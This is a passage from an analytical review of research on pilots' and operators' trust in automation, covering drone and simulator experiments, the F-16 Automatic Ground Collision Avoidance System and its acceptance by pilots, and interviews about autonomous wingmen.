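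*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) describes an experiment closer to the pilot's situation. The 28 participants flew an F-16 simulator while commanding four uncrewed aircraft from a tablet in the cockpit. Half were military pilots, averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and the rest had almost no flying experience. They flew four missions of up to 15 minutes each, in which they had to attack enemy air-defence sites and ignore decoys.

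The tablet combined the readings of the uncrewed aircraft into a confidence score from 0% to 100% for each of five possible targets. Under the rules of engagement, participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could open the readings from each aircraft to check the score. After each decision, they received a report on whether the target had been real.

The experimenters made some of the scores wrong. All five were right in one mission and all five were wrong in another. In a third mission the first three were right and the last two wrong, and in the fourth this order was reversed. (The paper's design table assigns two of these schedules differently from its results section, but only the version in the results section fits the pattern of trust.)

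Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the missions. It averaged 3.82 in the two missions that began with good recommendations and 2.37 in the two that began with bad ones. Participants also followed more recommendations and identified more targets correctly in the missions that began well. But when the quality of the scores changed partway through a mission, reported trust did not change significantly. Lee and See would call this poor temporal specificity. It could be dangerous in combat, where an enemy may start using decoys after the first few attacks. Each mission had only five targets, though, so participants had little time to notice a change.

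This experiment shows that people follow a live confidence score less when they find out that it is misleading. The scores were misleading in the bad missions, and participants had to discover this from the reports on their earlier decisions or from the individual sensors. Scielzo and Lin do not report how often participants opened the sensor readings. Nobody flew without the display, so the results do not show whether an accurate score would make a pilot hand over more than she would with no score.

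Participants' trust only partly matched their behaviour. The trust ratings they entered during the missions had no significant relationship with how often they followed recommendations. Trust scores from a questionnaire after each mission did correlate with how often they followed recommendations, at 0.48, so the two measures shared about 23% of their variation. The calculation counted several missions by the same person as separate observations, so this correlation is less certain than it looks. Both authors work for CAE, the training and simulation company that funded the study.

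### Changing the reliability without a display

Two US Army studies varied the automation's reliability and looked for a response from participants. The first, *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, October 2021), had 22 participants, all qualified operators of Shadow and Gray Eagle drones. It mentions that Shadow operators sometimes reject the drone's highly reliable automatic landing function and land by hand, which requires a complex checklist. This is a real example of the reluctance to use automation that live checks are supposed to overcome.

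The operators flew a 60-minute simulated mission, searching for an important person in a busy civilian area. As a second task, they tested software that alerted them to enemy armoured vehicles. For 11 operators, 90% of the alerts were correct, and for the other 11, 70% were. They all had to check the location of each alert and confirm or deny that a vehicle was there, so they could learn from experience how often the alerts were correct.

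The two groups did not differ significantly on either of the study's main trust questionnaires. For one questionnaire, the report gives a t value of 3.0 and a p value of 0.77. These can't both be right, but a t value of 0.30 would fit the p value and would mean a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. With so few people, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 1.0, so the experiment could easily have missed a large effect. The team had planned for 34 participants, but Covid restrictions cut recruitment short.

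Answers to individual questions suggest that the operators did notice the difference. Those with the better software agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently, and were more willing to believe it over themselves when they were uncertain. These two differences are weaker evidence than the full questionnaires, because examining many single questions will probably turn up some differences by chance.

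Tired operators seemed to distinguish more sharply between good and bad software. The gap in trust between the two accuracy groups was 5.02 points among the most tired operators and 0.41 among the least tired. Most of them had started their day at about 5:30 a.m. and began the experiment at about 6 p.m. With only 22 people split across two accuracy groups and three levels of tiredness, each combination had fewer than four people on average, so this finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

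Wilson and colleagues also recorded how operators used the software, for example how often they clicked on a suggested target, but they reported no comparison between the groups. Such a comparison would have shown only how operators responded to alerts, because the operators kept control of the camera throughout.

The second study did let people hand over tasks. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 Army aviators with an average age of 39 and about 2,200 flight hours. The Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory published their report, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, in its 2026 series. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, doing four jobs at once: tracking a target, managing resources, handling communications and monitoring system indicators.

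The aviators could switch on automation for any job at any time, and the researchers counted doing so as delegation. If performance on a job fell below a threshold, a prompt suggested automation, and the researchers counted switching it on in response as compliance. They measured reliance as how long the automation stayed on. The automation was 70% reliable in two of the trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

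Reliability made no significant difference to how much the aviators used the automation. Neither did their general tendency to trust technology, reported before the trials, or their trust in this automation, reported after each trial. But the type of job made a large difference to delegation.

| Job | Trials in which the aviator delegated it (of 68) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 | 87% |
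| Tracking | 51 | 75% |
| Communications | 25 | 37% |
| System monitoring | 24 | 35% |

Ranes and colleagues point out that the top two jobs need continuous attention or constant adjustment. Handing over tracking immediately frees an aviator's hand and a good deal of attention, while handing over an occasional radio task frees much less. This fits the model, in which doing a task by hand is worth less if it takes attention away from other things.

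The aviators' average workload rating was higher when they accepted a prompt (about 21) than when they did not (about 16), and the type of job had no significant effect. They also left automation on longer when they had chosen it themselves. Designers who want pilots to use a function might therefore do better to make it easy to start than to keep suggesting it.

Information about reliability might have made a difference even though reliability itself did not, because the aviators may not have known that the reliability changed. Their training covered the rules of the jobs, the workload ratings, and the prompts and controls. Ranes and colleagues do not report that anyone told the aviators how reliable the automation was.

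The aviators would also have had trouble working out how reliable the automation was. The researchers set the two levels by adjusting the automation's response times and how far it let performance drift, which may be less noticeable than an outright mistake. Suppose an aviator saw ten clear successes or failures in a trial. Automation that was 70% reliable would fail no more than twice in 38% of such trials, and automation that was 90% reliable would fail at least twice in 26% of them. Few people could tell the two apart in five minutes while doing other tasks.

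Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels good enough. That is plausible too, since performance scores were about one point higher for each extra 10% of time with automation on. A comparison of trust ratings after the 70% and 90% trials might have shown whether the aviators noticed a difference, but the report doesn't include one. Earlier studies found effects when the differences in reliability were larger or the exposure was longer. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment with several simulated drones in which people depended less on the less reliable automation over time.

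The finding that trust did not significantly predict delegation is harder to dismiss, because the aviators knew how much they trusted the automation. With 17 people, a correlation between a personal trait and behaviour has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. But there was no sign of one, with p values of 0.74 for the general tendency to trust and 0.99 for trust in this automation.

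The aviators also felt no less busy when they used the automation. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept watching the jobs they had handed over. If so, they were doing their own live checks, and a good monitor might have saved them effort even without leading them to delegate more. However, nobody's life depended on the results, and an aviator may be much less willing to hand over tracking in a real helicopter near the ground.

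### A simulator with run time assurance

For *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024) built a simulator in which one person and an AI pilot flew a surveillance mission off a coast in an autonomous aircraft with an onboard safety filter. The person had to classify ships while the aircraft stayed out of range of armed enemy vessels. The study used data from 27 participants, of whom 22 had never flown and 21 had no experience with AI. The US military is interested in such crews because they might allow intelligence analysts to fly missions without a trained pilot on board.

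Each participant worked with four versions of the AI pilot, at two levels of difficulty. The basic version followed a search pattern and went wherever the participant clicked. The second could refuse the participant's request. The third steered around enemy ships by itself, using a filter based on control barrier functions. The fourth could suggest a better search pattern, which the participant had to approve. The easier missions had 10 ships moving at 5 knots, and the harder ones had 20 moving at 15 knots.

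In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor and colleagues compare the basic version with the one that had the filter. In the easier missions, the aircraft suffered little damage with either version. In the harder missions, the filter greatly reduced the damage, though the missions took longer. Many participants said the filter let them delegate navigation while they classified ships.

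The filter sometimes failed when many ships were close together, because the software could find no course that satisfied all its limits. It gave no warning and kept flying the aircraft toward the enemy. Participants could have clicked on a safer point, but in at least five missions the aircraft suffered heavy damage after such a failure. Participants who experienced a failure said afterwards that they trusted the system less.

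These participants could have seen the danger on the map, which showed the ships and the areas their weapons could reach. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the screen just as much with the filter as without it, but much of that looking was to classify ships. A display can contain everything an operator needs to catch a failure and still be a poor way to check a system while it operates if nothing draws attention to the failure.

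The filter also seemed to reduce people's awareness of the situation. After the harder missions, 70.3% of participants correctly answered a question about what had happened when they used the basic version, compared with 44.4% when they used the filter. But the questions differed between versions. For example, one for the basic version asked how many red targets had appeared, while one for the filter asked which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships, which may have been harder to answer. The same problem affects the finding that awareness in the harder missions was highest with the version that needed approval for a new search pattern.

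The participants' comments are at least as informative about delegation as the damage scores. Most said that in real life they would let the AI pilot handle general navigation but would be reluctant to trust it with precise flying close to enemy ships. They would therefore take back control in the situation the filter was meant for, which was reasonable because the filter failed when ships were crowded together. A few people continually overrode the search pattern because they preferred to choose their own, which had little to do with checking whether the system was working.

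The researchers decided which version each participant used in each mission, so the experiment does not show who would have chosen the filter. It also did not vary what participants could see of the filter's condition. A small change would test the effect of that information directly by giving half the participants an alarm whenever the software found no safe course. Researchers could then count how many participants rerouted the aircraft in time, and see whether those with the alarm left navigation to the AI pilot more often in later missions.

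### Trust in a swarm that sends occasional reports

Operators of distant machines may get only brief updates. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, studied how trust changes under these conditions. Their 51 unpaid participants supervised a simulated swarm of robots searching a 50 km by 50 km area for 30 survivors. The swarm reported its progress only when the share of survivors found had changed enough. While doing subtraction problems, participants could spread the swarm out to search faster or draw it in to detect survivors more reliably.

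During each session, participants reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. If they reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused until they did. Williams and colleagues then fitted a model to each person's reports. In simplified form,

next trust = A × current trust + B × recent performance + G.

"Recent performance" is the current rate of finding survivors relative to a benchmark from the session so far. The model uses one set of values for A, B and G when the rate is above the benchmark and another when it is below.

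The participants' fitted models fell into three groups. In the largest (59.2% of people), the effects of good and bad performance lasted about equally long. People in the second group (32.6%) lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and about 8% did the reverse. These percentages correspond to 29, 16 and four people out of 49, so two participants were apparently left out of the grouping. The smallest group is too small to say much about.

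Even people in the largest group reacted more strongly to bad news than to good. For them, B was about 24 when performance was below the benchmark and about 9 when it was above, so a shortfall had nearly three times the immediate effect of an equally large improvement. This agrees with Lee and See's review, which found that a system's worst behaviour affects trust disproportionately. An operator who receives equal amounts of good and bad news about a system may therefore trust it less than before.

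The model fits some people better than others. In the group that was quick to lose trust, the values of B are negative, which would mean that finding survivors faster made people trust the swarm less. Their trust was more likely falling for reasons the model left out. The participants also chose the swarm's spacing themselves, so a poor result could have been partly their own fault.

Williams and colleagues hope that software could use such a model to estimate an operator's trust and adjust what the system does. That would be useful only if trust predicts what the operator will do, and their results cover only predictions of trust. The swarm did the searching throughout, so supervisors were adjusting a system that was already assigned the task. Everyone received the same kind of report, so the study can't show whether more frequent reports would have changed the supervisors' behaviour.

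### From following advice to handing over a task

More agreement with a machine is not always an improvement, even when the machine only gives advice. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), operators make a decision, see the software's output and explanation, and then decide again, so the researchers can separate useful changes of mind from harmful ones.

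Suppose the pilot labels 100 objects and then sees the software's labels. In 20 cases she is wrong and the software is right, and she switches to its answer in 15 of them. In ten cases she is right and the software is wrong, and she keeps her own answer in six. After a confidence display is added, she switches in 18 of the first 20 cases but keeps her own answer in only three of the other ten. She agrees with the software more often, but the number of correct labels is the same.

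This method could show whether a live confidence score helps participants use advice well, but not whether they would let the software search alone, because they label every object first. The same limit applies to most of the experiments that gave people information about reliability. In the Canadian studies, participants always decided whether to shoot. In the F-16 simulator, the uncrewed aircraft carried out orders, but the experiment measured whether participants followed a recommendation about a target.

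The aviators in the study by Ranes and colleagues could choose freely what to hand over, but had no information about reliability beyond what they could observe. That study measured delegation most directly, while the experiments that supplied reliability information measured something else. None of them therefore tests the claim that operators hold back from delegating because they lack real-time verification. The aviators' results do count against a strong version of the claim, in which people delegate little until they have a live check, because the aviators handed over resource management in 87% of trials without one. But they risked only a score, and the claim is mainly about operators who have more to lose.

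Reported trust can't fill this gap. It rose and fell with the quality of the recommendations in the F-16 simulator and with reliance in the first Canadian experiment, but it did not predict the aviators' use of automation. This may be because trust questionnaires measure how good people think the machine is, which is mainly what they consider when deciding whether to believe an answer, whereas handing over a task also depends on workload.

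Researchers could adapt the aviators' test fairly easily by making the automation fail much more often partway through a longer trial and giving half the aviators an indicator that showed the change within a few seconds. If aviators decide what to delegate based on live checks, those with the indicator should hand over more jobs while the automation is working well and take them back sooner when it gets worse. A third group could receive only a statement of average reliability, which would separate the effect of the live check from that of a briefing.

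Such a test would need more people than these studies had. Suppose 50% of aviators would hand over a job without the indicator and 70% would with it. If each aviator made one decision, researchers would need about 90 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Having each aviator make several decisions would reduce that number, but 17 would probably still be too few.

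## Automatic ground collision avoidance in F-16 squadrons

The people in those experiments risked little more than a low score, but F-16 pilots in the US Air Force have faced a similar choice with their lives at stake since 2014. Their aircraft have the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and gives control back to the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, point out that pilots can switch it off during operations, so leaving it on is a form of delegation.

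The system protects against "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented in cloud, too busy with a target to notice the danger, or unconscious after a hard turn that drained blood from the brain. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities.

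The Air Force first tried warning pilots, but a Pentagon safety council found in 2005–06 that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems. Niedober, Ho and colleagues give several reasons why warnings fall short in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. False alarms lead pilots to turn the systems off. Pilots may also misread a warning or fly the wrong escape maneuver, and an unconscious pilot can't respond. Giving pilots live information was therefore not enough, because they still had to act on it.

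### From terrain map to recovery

Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's navigation system to locate it on a digital map of the terrain. It predicts the aircraft's path, including the escape manoeuvre, and continuously compares it with a profile of the nearby ground built from the map. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times normal gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

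Automatic ground collision avoidance is run time assurance with the human pilot as the untrusted controller. The two are also linked historically. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog recount how NASA extended the fighter system to other aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration then heard of the work, and a group formed to write F3269.

The first version, begun in 1984, used a radar altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground beneath it and so gives little warning of a ridge ahead. Versions with a digital map followed between 1990 and 1992.

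The engineers ranked three design principles: first, do no harm to the pilot or aircraft; second, do not impede the mission; and third, avoid collisions. Collision avoidance comes last, even though it is the system's purpose, because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots find it dangerous or disruptive and switch it off.

### The nuisance budget

During a dangerous approach to the ground, the system must take over late enough that the pilot would not resent it as premature, but early enough that a maximum-performance recovery would still clear the ground. The time between these two limits is the *nuisance budget*.

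In 1997, the Air Force and Sweden ran flight tests to measure how late pilots were comfortable pulling up. Pilots flew toward terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which helped the team identify recoveries that a pilot had accidentally begun earlier or later than intended. The acceptable limit was about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft could still recover.

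Niedober and colleagues found that a takeover had to be aggressive and timely to be acceptable. An aggressive recovery uses much of the aircraft's manoeuvring ability, as a pilot would in an emergency. A gentler one would have to begin sooner, when the pilot might still see no danger.

Earlier designers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. A simplified calculation shows why time works better. Suppose an aircraft is diving toward flat ground at a constant 200 m/s (about 390 knots) with its wings level, and that it reaches 5 g at once. With v for speed, g for gravitational acceleration and θ for the dive angle, the height it loses while pulling up is

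(v²/g) × ln[(5 − cos θ) / 4].

| Dive angle | Rate of descent | Height lost in the pull-up | Height 1.5 seconds before the last safe moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 35 m/s | 16 m | 68 m |
| 30° | 100 m/s | 135 m | 285 m |
| 50° | 153 m/s | 349 m | 579 m |

A limit of 1.5 seconds works in both the 10° and the 30° dive. Always triggering at 285 m would suit the 30° dive, but in the 10° dive the system would take control nearly eight seconds before the last safe moment, which would infuriate a pilot flying low on purpose. Always triggering at 68 m would be far too late in the 30° dive.

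The engineers also used the 1.5 seconds to allow for errors in the map, the sensors and the prediction of the escape manoeuvre. In the example, a 40 m error in height takes up 0.4 seconds of this allowance in the 30° dive and almost 1.2 seconds in the 10° dive. Low, shallow flying therefore leaves the smallest margin for error, and pilots flying this way may be especially sensitive to interruptions.

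The fielded system still makes some unnecessary recoveries. A test pilot told Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, that he had found "few unnecessary fly ups", which came from formation flying, steep dives or air-to-air manoeuvring. He said a pilot who recognises one can easily override it. A pilot can therefore reject a single recovery and keep the system's protection for the rest of the flight.

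### The chevrons

The pilot can also see a takeover coming. When the system detects a possible collision, two chevrons appear at the left and right of the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot, and move toward each other as the danger grows. According to Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, the chevrons meet when 1.5 seconds remain, and the pull-up begins.

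In the Defense Science Board's terms, the chevrons mainly add predictability, and the pilot can pull up first if she prefers to fly the recovery herself. They also let her roughly check the system in flight. If she is diving at a hillside in clear weather and no chevrons appear, she has reason to suspect a fault. But at night or in cloud she can't compare the chevrons with the ground, and if the aircraft's position on the map is wrong, the chevrons will be wrong.

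The test pilots disagreed about whether the fielded aircraft should display the chevrons by default. Developmental test pilots, who check whether a design works, typically wanted them off, while operational test pilots, who check how a system will serve in the field, typically wanted them on. Supporters valued the chance to recover before the automation did, while opponents feared that pilots would use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground.

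### Interviews with 15 test pilots

Pilots had not always welcomed the system. Brill, Rupert and Swanberg (2017), in *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*, say it met "fierce resistance" from pilots and blame distrust for its long delay. The paper also discusses a 2015 Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed 11 people. The crew had become disoriented in fog at night, set up an automatic hover and engaged it far too late. The paper attributes this to distrust too, but presents no evidence of what the crew thought of the automation. Disorientation alone might explain why they engaged the hover so late.

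Several things besides distrust delayed Auto GCAS. The Air Force ran out of money to develop it in 1996, which led Sweden to join. Koltai and colleagues heard that combat systems often got funding ahead of safety systems, and that some decision makers believed good pilots don't crash. The programme gained momentum after the defense secretary ordered the services in 2003 to halve their accidents. Analysts then concluded that fighter units could reach that goal only with an automatic system. According to Air Combat Command, the same line of research produced an estimate that each dollar spent would save $65 worth of aircraft.

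As the system neared service, a team led by Nhut Ho of California State University, Northridge, began studying how people came to trust it. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* dates this work to 2012–2014. The team recruited 15 experimental test pilots, aged 28 to 65, who had all flown with Auto GCAS and had a median of 2.5 years' experience with it. The pilots answered an online questionnaire, then gave interviews of about 20 to 60 minutes, which the team searched for common themes. The team also watched test missions and joined the pilots at meals and conferences.

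Lyons and colleagues report that pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Pilots said it did not take over sooner than they would have pulled up themselves. They also liked that it recovered with a wings-level pull-up, which matched their training, and said the chevrons helped them anticipate what the aircraft would do. Seeing the system work repeatedly in tests also increased their trust. They already had some trust in it before first flying with it because they respected the engineers, and they said they were more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it.

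Eleven of the pilots plotted their trust in the system against what they thought it could do, both when they first met it and at the time of the study. They tended to start with too little trust and end just below the line where trust matches capability. The pilots called this remaining caution healthy scepticism, a habit their training encourages. They supplied both values and drew their starting point from memory, so the graph shows only that their trust came to match their own opinion of the system, which could have been wrong.

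The team also asked the pilots how much automation they would accept on a ten-point scale. Most chose level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people trained to make life-or-death decisions themselves will delegate only what they can check as it happens, though these pilots had already watched the system work many times.

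Other attitudes could have led pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. Some thought it would benefit their colleagues but that they were too good to need it. False rumours also did harm, including one that blamed the system for failing in a crash when the aircraft had not been carrying it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto GCAS when they had flown with a different system.

Confidence of this kind makes nuisance activations matter more, which may explain why a confident group of pilots would care so much about them. As an invented example, suppose a pilot counts her own death as a loss of a million points and a nuisance activation as a loss of 50. If she puts her chance of needing the system at one in 100,000 per flight, leaving it on is worth about ten points a flight, and she should tolerate one nuisance activation every five flights. If she is confident enough in her flying to put the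 chance at one in ten million, leaving it on is worth about 0.1 points a flight, and she should switch it off if nuisance activations happen more than once in 500 flights.

Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people who helped develop the system may have been unusually positive about it, and that interviews can't establish cause and effect. The study also predates the system's use in squadrons. It recorded what test pilots thought and expected, and did not measure how often anyone switched the system off.

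### Pilots in operational squadrons

Researchers later surveyed 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots online about their attitudes to the system and measured several psychological factors. Trust was related to the pilots' characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situation. Only about 12%, or roughly 17 pilots, reported that the system had ever activated while they were flying. The rest had to base their opinions on things like briefings, other pilots' stories, the displays and the absence of unwanted takeovers.

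Another analysis of survey answers from 142 F-16 pilots looked at use as well as trust. Pilots' belief that the system was useful was strongly related to how they used it, and its ease of use was moderately related to how useful they thought it was. But the survey relied on pilots' own reports of use rather than aircraft records, and a pilot who thinks well of the system may remember leaving it on more often than she did.

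*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year of a field study that followed the system into service over several years. The researchers interviewed F-16 pilots about the system's displays, the stories they had heard about it, how well they understood it, how their opinions of it had developed and whether it had changed their flying. They found that pilots generally received it well and trusted it appropriately.

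The pilots trusted the system partly because it had performed reliably and saved lives, though they kept some of the test pilots' scepticism. They also attributed faults to hardware problems. Separating hardware faults from software faults could be sensible, because a broken component on one aircraft is weak evidence about the software on another. This resembles the functional specificity that Lee and See describe. But it could also make pilots too forgiving, since a hardware fault can remove the protection as completely as a software error can.

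The researchers were surprised to hear that activations did not harm pilots' reputations. Some people in the profession believe that good pilots don't crash, and a pilot who feared embarrassment after the system took over would have a reason to switch it off. A better display would not remove that reason, because it has nothing to do with whether the pilot can check the system.

Like the earlier work, the field study relied on what pilots told interviewers. The obvious way to measure use would be to record the switch position on each flight, along with each override and its circumstances. Without those records, the studies are much better evidence that pilots came to accept Auto GCAS than of how much they used it.

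### A save over Arizona and the count since

Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a flight on 5 May 2016, when a trainee from an allied country, call sign Ocho, was practising combat manoeuvres with an Arizona Air National Guard squadron. Ocho rolled and pulled into a turn while watching his instructor's F-16. Under high g-forces, his vision usually narrowed gradually, which warned him that he might faint. This time he lost consciousness without warning.

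Ocho's instructor called "recover" several times over the radio. Ocho woke, was confused for about a second and saw the ground coming up fast. He began to pull back on the stick, but Auto GCAS had already activated and was rolling the aircraft upright. The head-up display recorded the episode, and an aviation news site published the video. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, called the clip extraordinary and reported that this was the fourth confirmed save.

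By then the system was on more than 600 F-16s. The latest official count, an undated one from the Air Force Research Laboratory, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014; one of the aircraft presumably had two people on board. The F-35 received the system in 2019. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that the Air Force was still maintaining it on F-16s in March 2026. In December 2026, the Israeli news site Walla reported in *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) that Lockheed Martin would supply it for Israel's F-16s in a deal worth tens of millions of dollars.

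Saves like Ocho's became evidence for pilots who had never experienced an activation. The vice commander of an F-16 training wing told Fighter Sweep that "the documented saves are impressive". Brill and colleagues list visibility, the interviews, the transparent design and repeated improvement among the things that fostered trust. Ocho and his instructor also met the engineers and test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base, which gave the instructor a better understanding of how much the system had been tested.

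A save is unusually clear evidence that the system works. When an aircraft pulls itself out of a dive while its pilot is unconscious, almost nobody can doubt that it would otherwise have crashed. Other pilots can watch the flight recording, and they may hear about the save from someone they know.

The saves are weaker statistical evidence of the system's reliability than the tests. Air Combat Command reports that testing up to 2010 produced 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If these were independent and resembled real emergencies, they would put the failure rate below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. Eleven saves with no failures would only put it below about 24%. The official count of saves also leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

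The often-quoted 98% figure comes from the designers' goal of preventing up to that share of past crashes of this kind. It doesn't measure how often the system works in service. Lyons and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a reliability that test pilots had experienced, which shows that a design goal can become part of a system's reputation.

### Which of these changes won pilots over

Auto GCAS is probably the best-documented case of combat pilots accepting a machine that takes control from them. It came with live cues, demonstrations, very few false takeovers and a manoeuvre that pilots already knew. Because these were introduced together, nobody can tell how much each contributed to pilots' acceptance. A pilot who praised the chevrons might have hated them on a system that interrupted her every week, and Ocho's video might have persuaded her to accept the system even without them.

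Some evidence suggests that the live cues were not essential. Many test pilots who knew the system well wanted the chevrons off by default, which would be surprising if pilots needed them to accept the system. However, these pilots had learned to trust the system while the chevrons were available. Koltai and colleagues raise the possibility that test pilots' experience with the chevrons could make the cues unnecessary for the squadrons, but squadron pilots don't automatically have that experience.

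The system is also most valuable when the pilot can't check it. While unconscious, Ocho could not have watched the chevrons or judged whether the recovery was starting at the right time. Any decision to rely on the system in such an emergency has to be based on what the pilot knew beforehand, not on a live display. That knowledge can come from tests, training, earlier saves and ordinary flights on which the chevrons behave as expected.

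This case offers limited evidence about handing over a whole mission. Auto GCAS checks the pilot's flying, whereas the pilot of the search aircraft needs something to check the machine's. Auto GCAS acts for a few seconds, with a goal that everyone agrees on, and the pilot usually learns at once whether it worked. An autonomous search may run for eight minutes, and its mistakes may never be discovered. An unconscious pilot also can't fly the aircraft manually, so delegating is unusually valuable. Air forces have since studied pilots' views of a related system that avoids collisions between aircraft, and of robotic wingmen, where the machine has more to do.

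### Flying lower because the system is there

The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. Three of the 15 test pilots said that having the system would change how they flew, and one said he was already more comfortable flying lower. Ho and colleagues later found that the anticipation cue could change how squadron pilots flew on operations. A pilot could use the safety system in combat, judging from the gap between the chevrons how much lower she could fly.

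This would not necessarily cancel the benefit. If the system prevented 98% of ground collisions, pilots would have to get into such danger 50 times as often for crashes to be as common as without it. But the 98% came from accidents among pilots who flew without the system. Pilots who deliberately fly close to the ground may more often meet conditions the system handles badly, and in low, shallow flight a small error in height uses up most of the 1.5 seconds.

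The chevrons could therefore help some pilots anticipate a takeover but tempt others to fly in ways that trigger one. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to compare how low two groups of pilots flew, one with the chevrons and one without. If the researchers also let pilots switch the system off and recorded when they did, the experiment could measure how much more pilots delegate to the system when they have a live cue, and how much risk that adds.

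## Interviews and field trials on robotic wingmen and combat vehicles

Auto GCAS controls an F-16 for a few seconds at a time, whereas an autonomous wingman would fly itself alongside a crewed fighter for a whole mission and carry out orders from the formation's lead pilot. Researchers who were interviewing operational pilots about ground collision avoidance also asked them about autonomous wingmen, and presented the answers in 2017.

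Interviewers spoke to 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots from 11 units, for 20 to 30 minutes each. The pilots read descriptions of the wingman and of a system that would automatically prevent collisions between aircraft. The interviewers then asked what the biggest "trust barrier" would be for each system, and pilots could name more than one. The table lists the main answers.

| System | F-16 pilots | F-22 pilots |
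|---|---|---|
| Automatic air collision avoidance | Reliability, data links, interference | Interference, tactical disadvantage in combat |
| Autonomous wingman | Workload, reliability, no human decision maker | Workload, no human decision maker, ability to adapt |

### Interference from air collision avoidance

The air collision system predicts the paths of nearby aircraft and takes control if they are about to collide. It had already flown in tests before the interviews. Pilots worried that it would stop them from flying close together on purpose, as they do when they practise dogfighting or inspect another aircraft for battle damage. Some also feared that an escape manoeuvre in tight formation would steer one aircraft into another.

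A better display would do little about most of these objections, because a pilot may know exactly what the system is about to do and still not want it to. Pilots would accept the system more readily if it acted only at the last moment, and they did see value in it as a last-ditch manoeuvre, provided it was very reliable and rarely interfered.

After the interviews, most of the pilots could talk to an expert on the system. The researchers report that the pilots' trust rose almost at once when the expert showed them a video of a successful test, in which two aircraft passed close to each other at high speed. This evidence is anecdotal, because nobody repeated the interview questions after the video. The pilots also saw only a success, and the researchers recommend showing failures too, because a successful video can make inexperienced people trust a system too much. If the effect was real,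 it came from evidence about past performance, and the pilots gained no new way to check the system in flight.

### The wingman as extra work

Pilots wanted to know the wingman's intent, status, abilities and limits, but the need for this information was not among the main barriers for either group. Workload was the top concern. This counts against the idea that operators are reluctant mainly because they lack live checks.

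The categories overlap, though. A pilot who answers "reliability" might be satisfied by a wingman that fails less often, or by one that fails just as often but warns her in time. The lack of a human decision maker is also partly a checking problem, since a lead pilot can radio a human wingman to ask what he is doing. Other worries, such as who would be accountable for the wingman's actions, had less to do with checking.

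The two wishes conflict because information about the wingman takes time to read. Suppose a pilot leads four wingmen, each of which sends a status update every 20 seconds, and she needs two seconds to read each one. She would spend 24 seconds of every minute reading. If each wingman reported only problems, about once every five minutes, and she spent ten seconds on each report, this would fall to eight seconds a minute. But she would then depend on each wingman to detect its own problems, and she would get no report from one that was searching the wrong valley and had not detected the error.

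The researchers suggest doing some of this work before the mission. Pilots could learn how the wingman ranks its goals and which rules it follows, then train with it in situations that test its limits. A pilot who knows that her wingman will abandon a search to avoid a missile doesn't need a message explaining why it has turned away.

### Prototype wingmen in 2026

The US Air Force now has prototypes of such aircraft, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft. AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026) is the transcript of an air force association panel that included officers running the programme. One of them, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees fighter purchases, said pilots at first wanted to see every piece of information and control every small action. After watching the software perform a task hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and began giving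 it broad instructions, like plays in American football. They did this especially when their own tasks became more demanding.

This is the most direct account of how pilots' wishes change with experience, and it fits the expected-value model, in which a check becomes unnecessary after a long enough record of successes. But it is one officer's recollection, without numbers, from a man responsible for making the programme succeed. Pilots who wanted less on the screen because they were busy may have had too little information, rather than enough trust to do without it.

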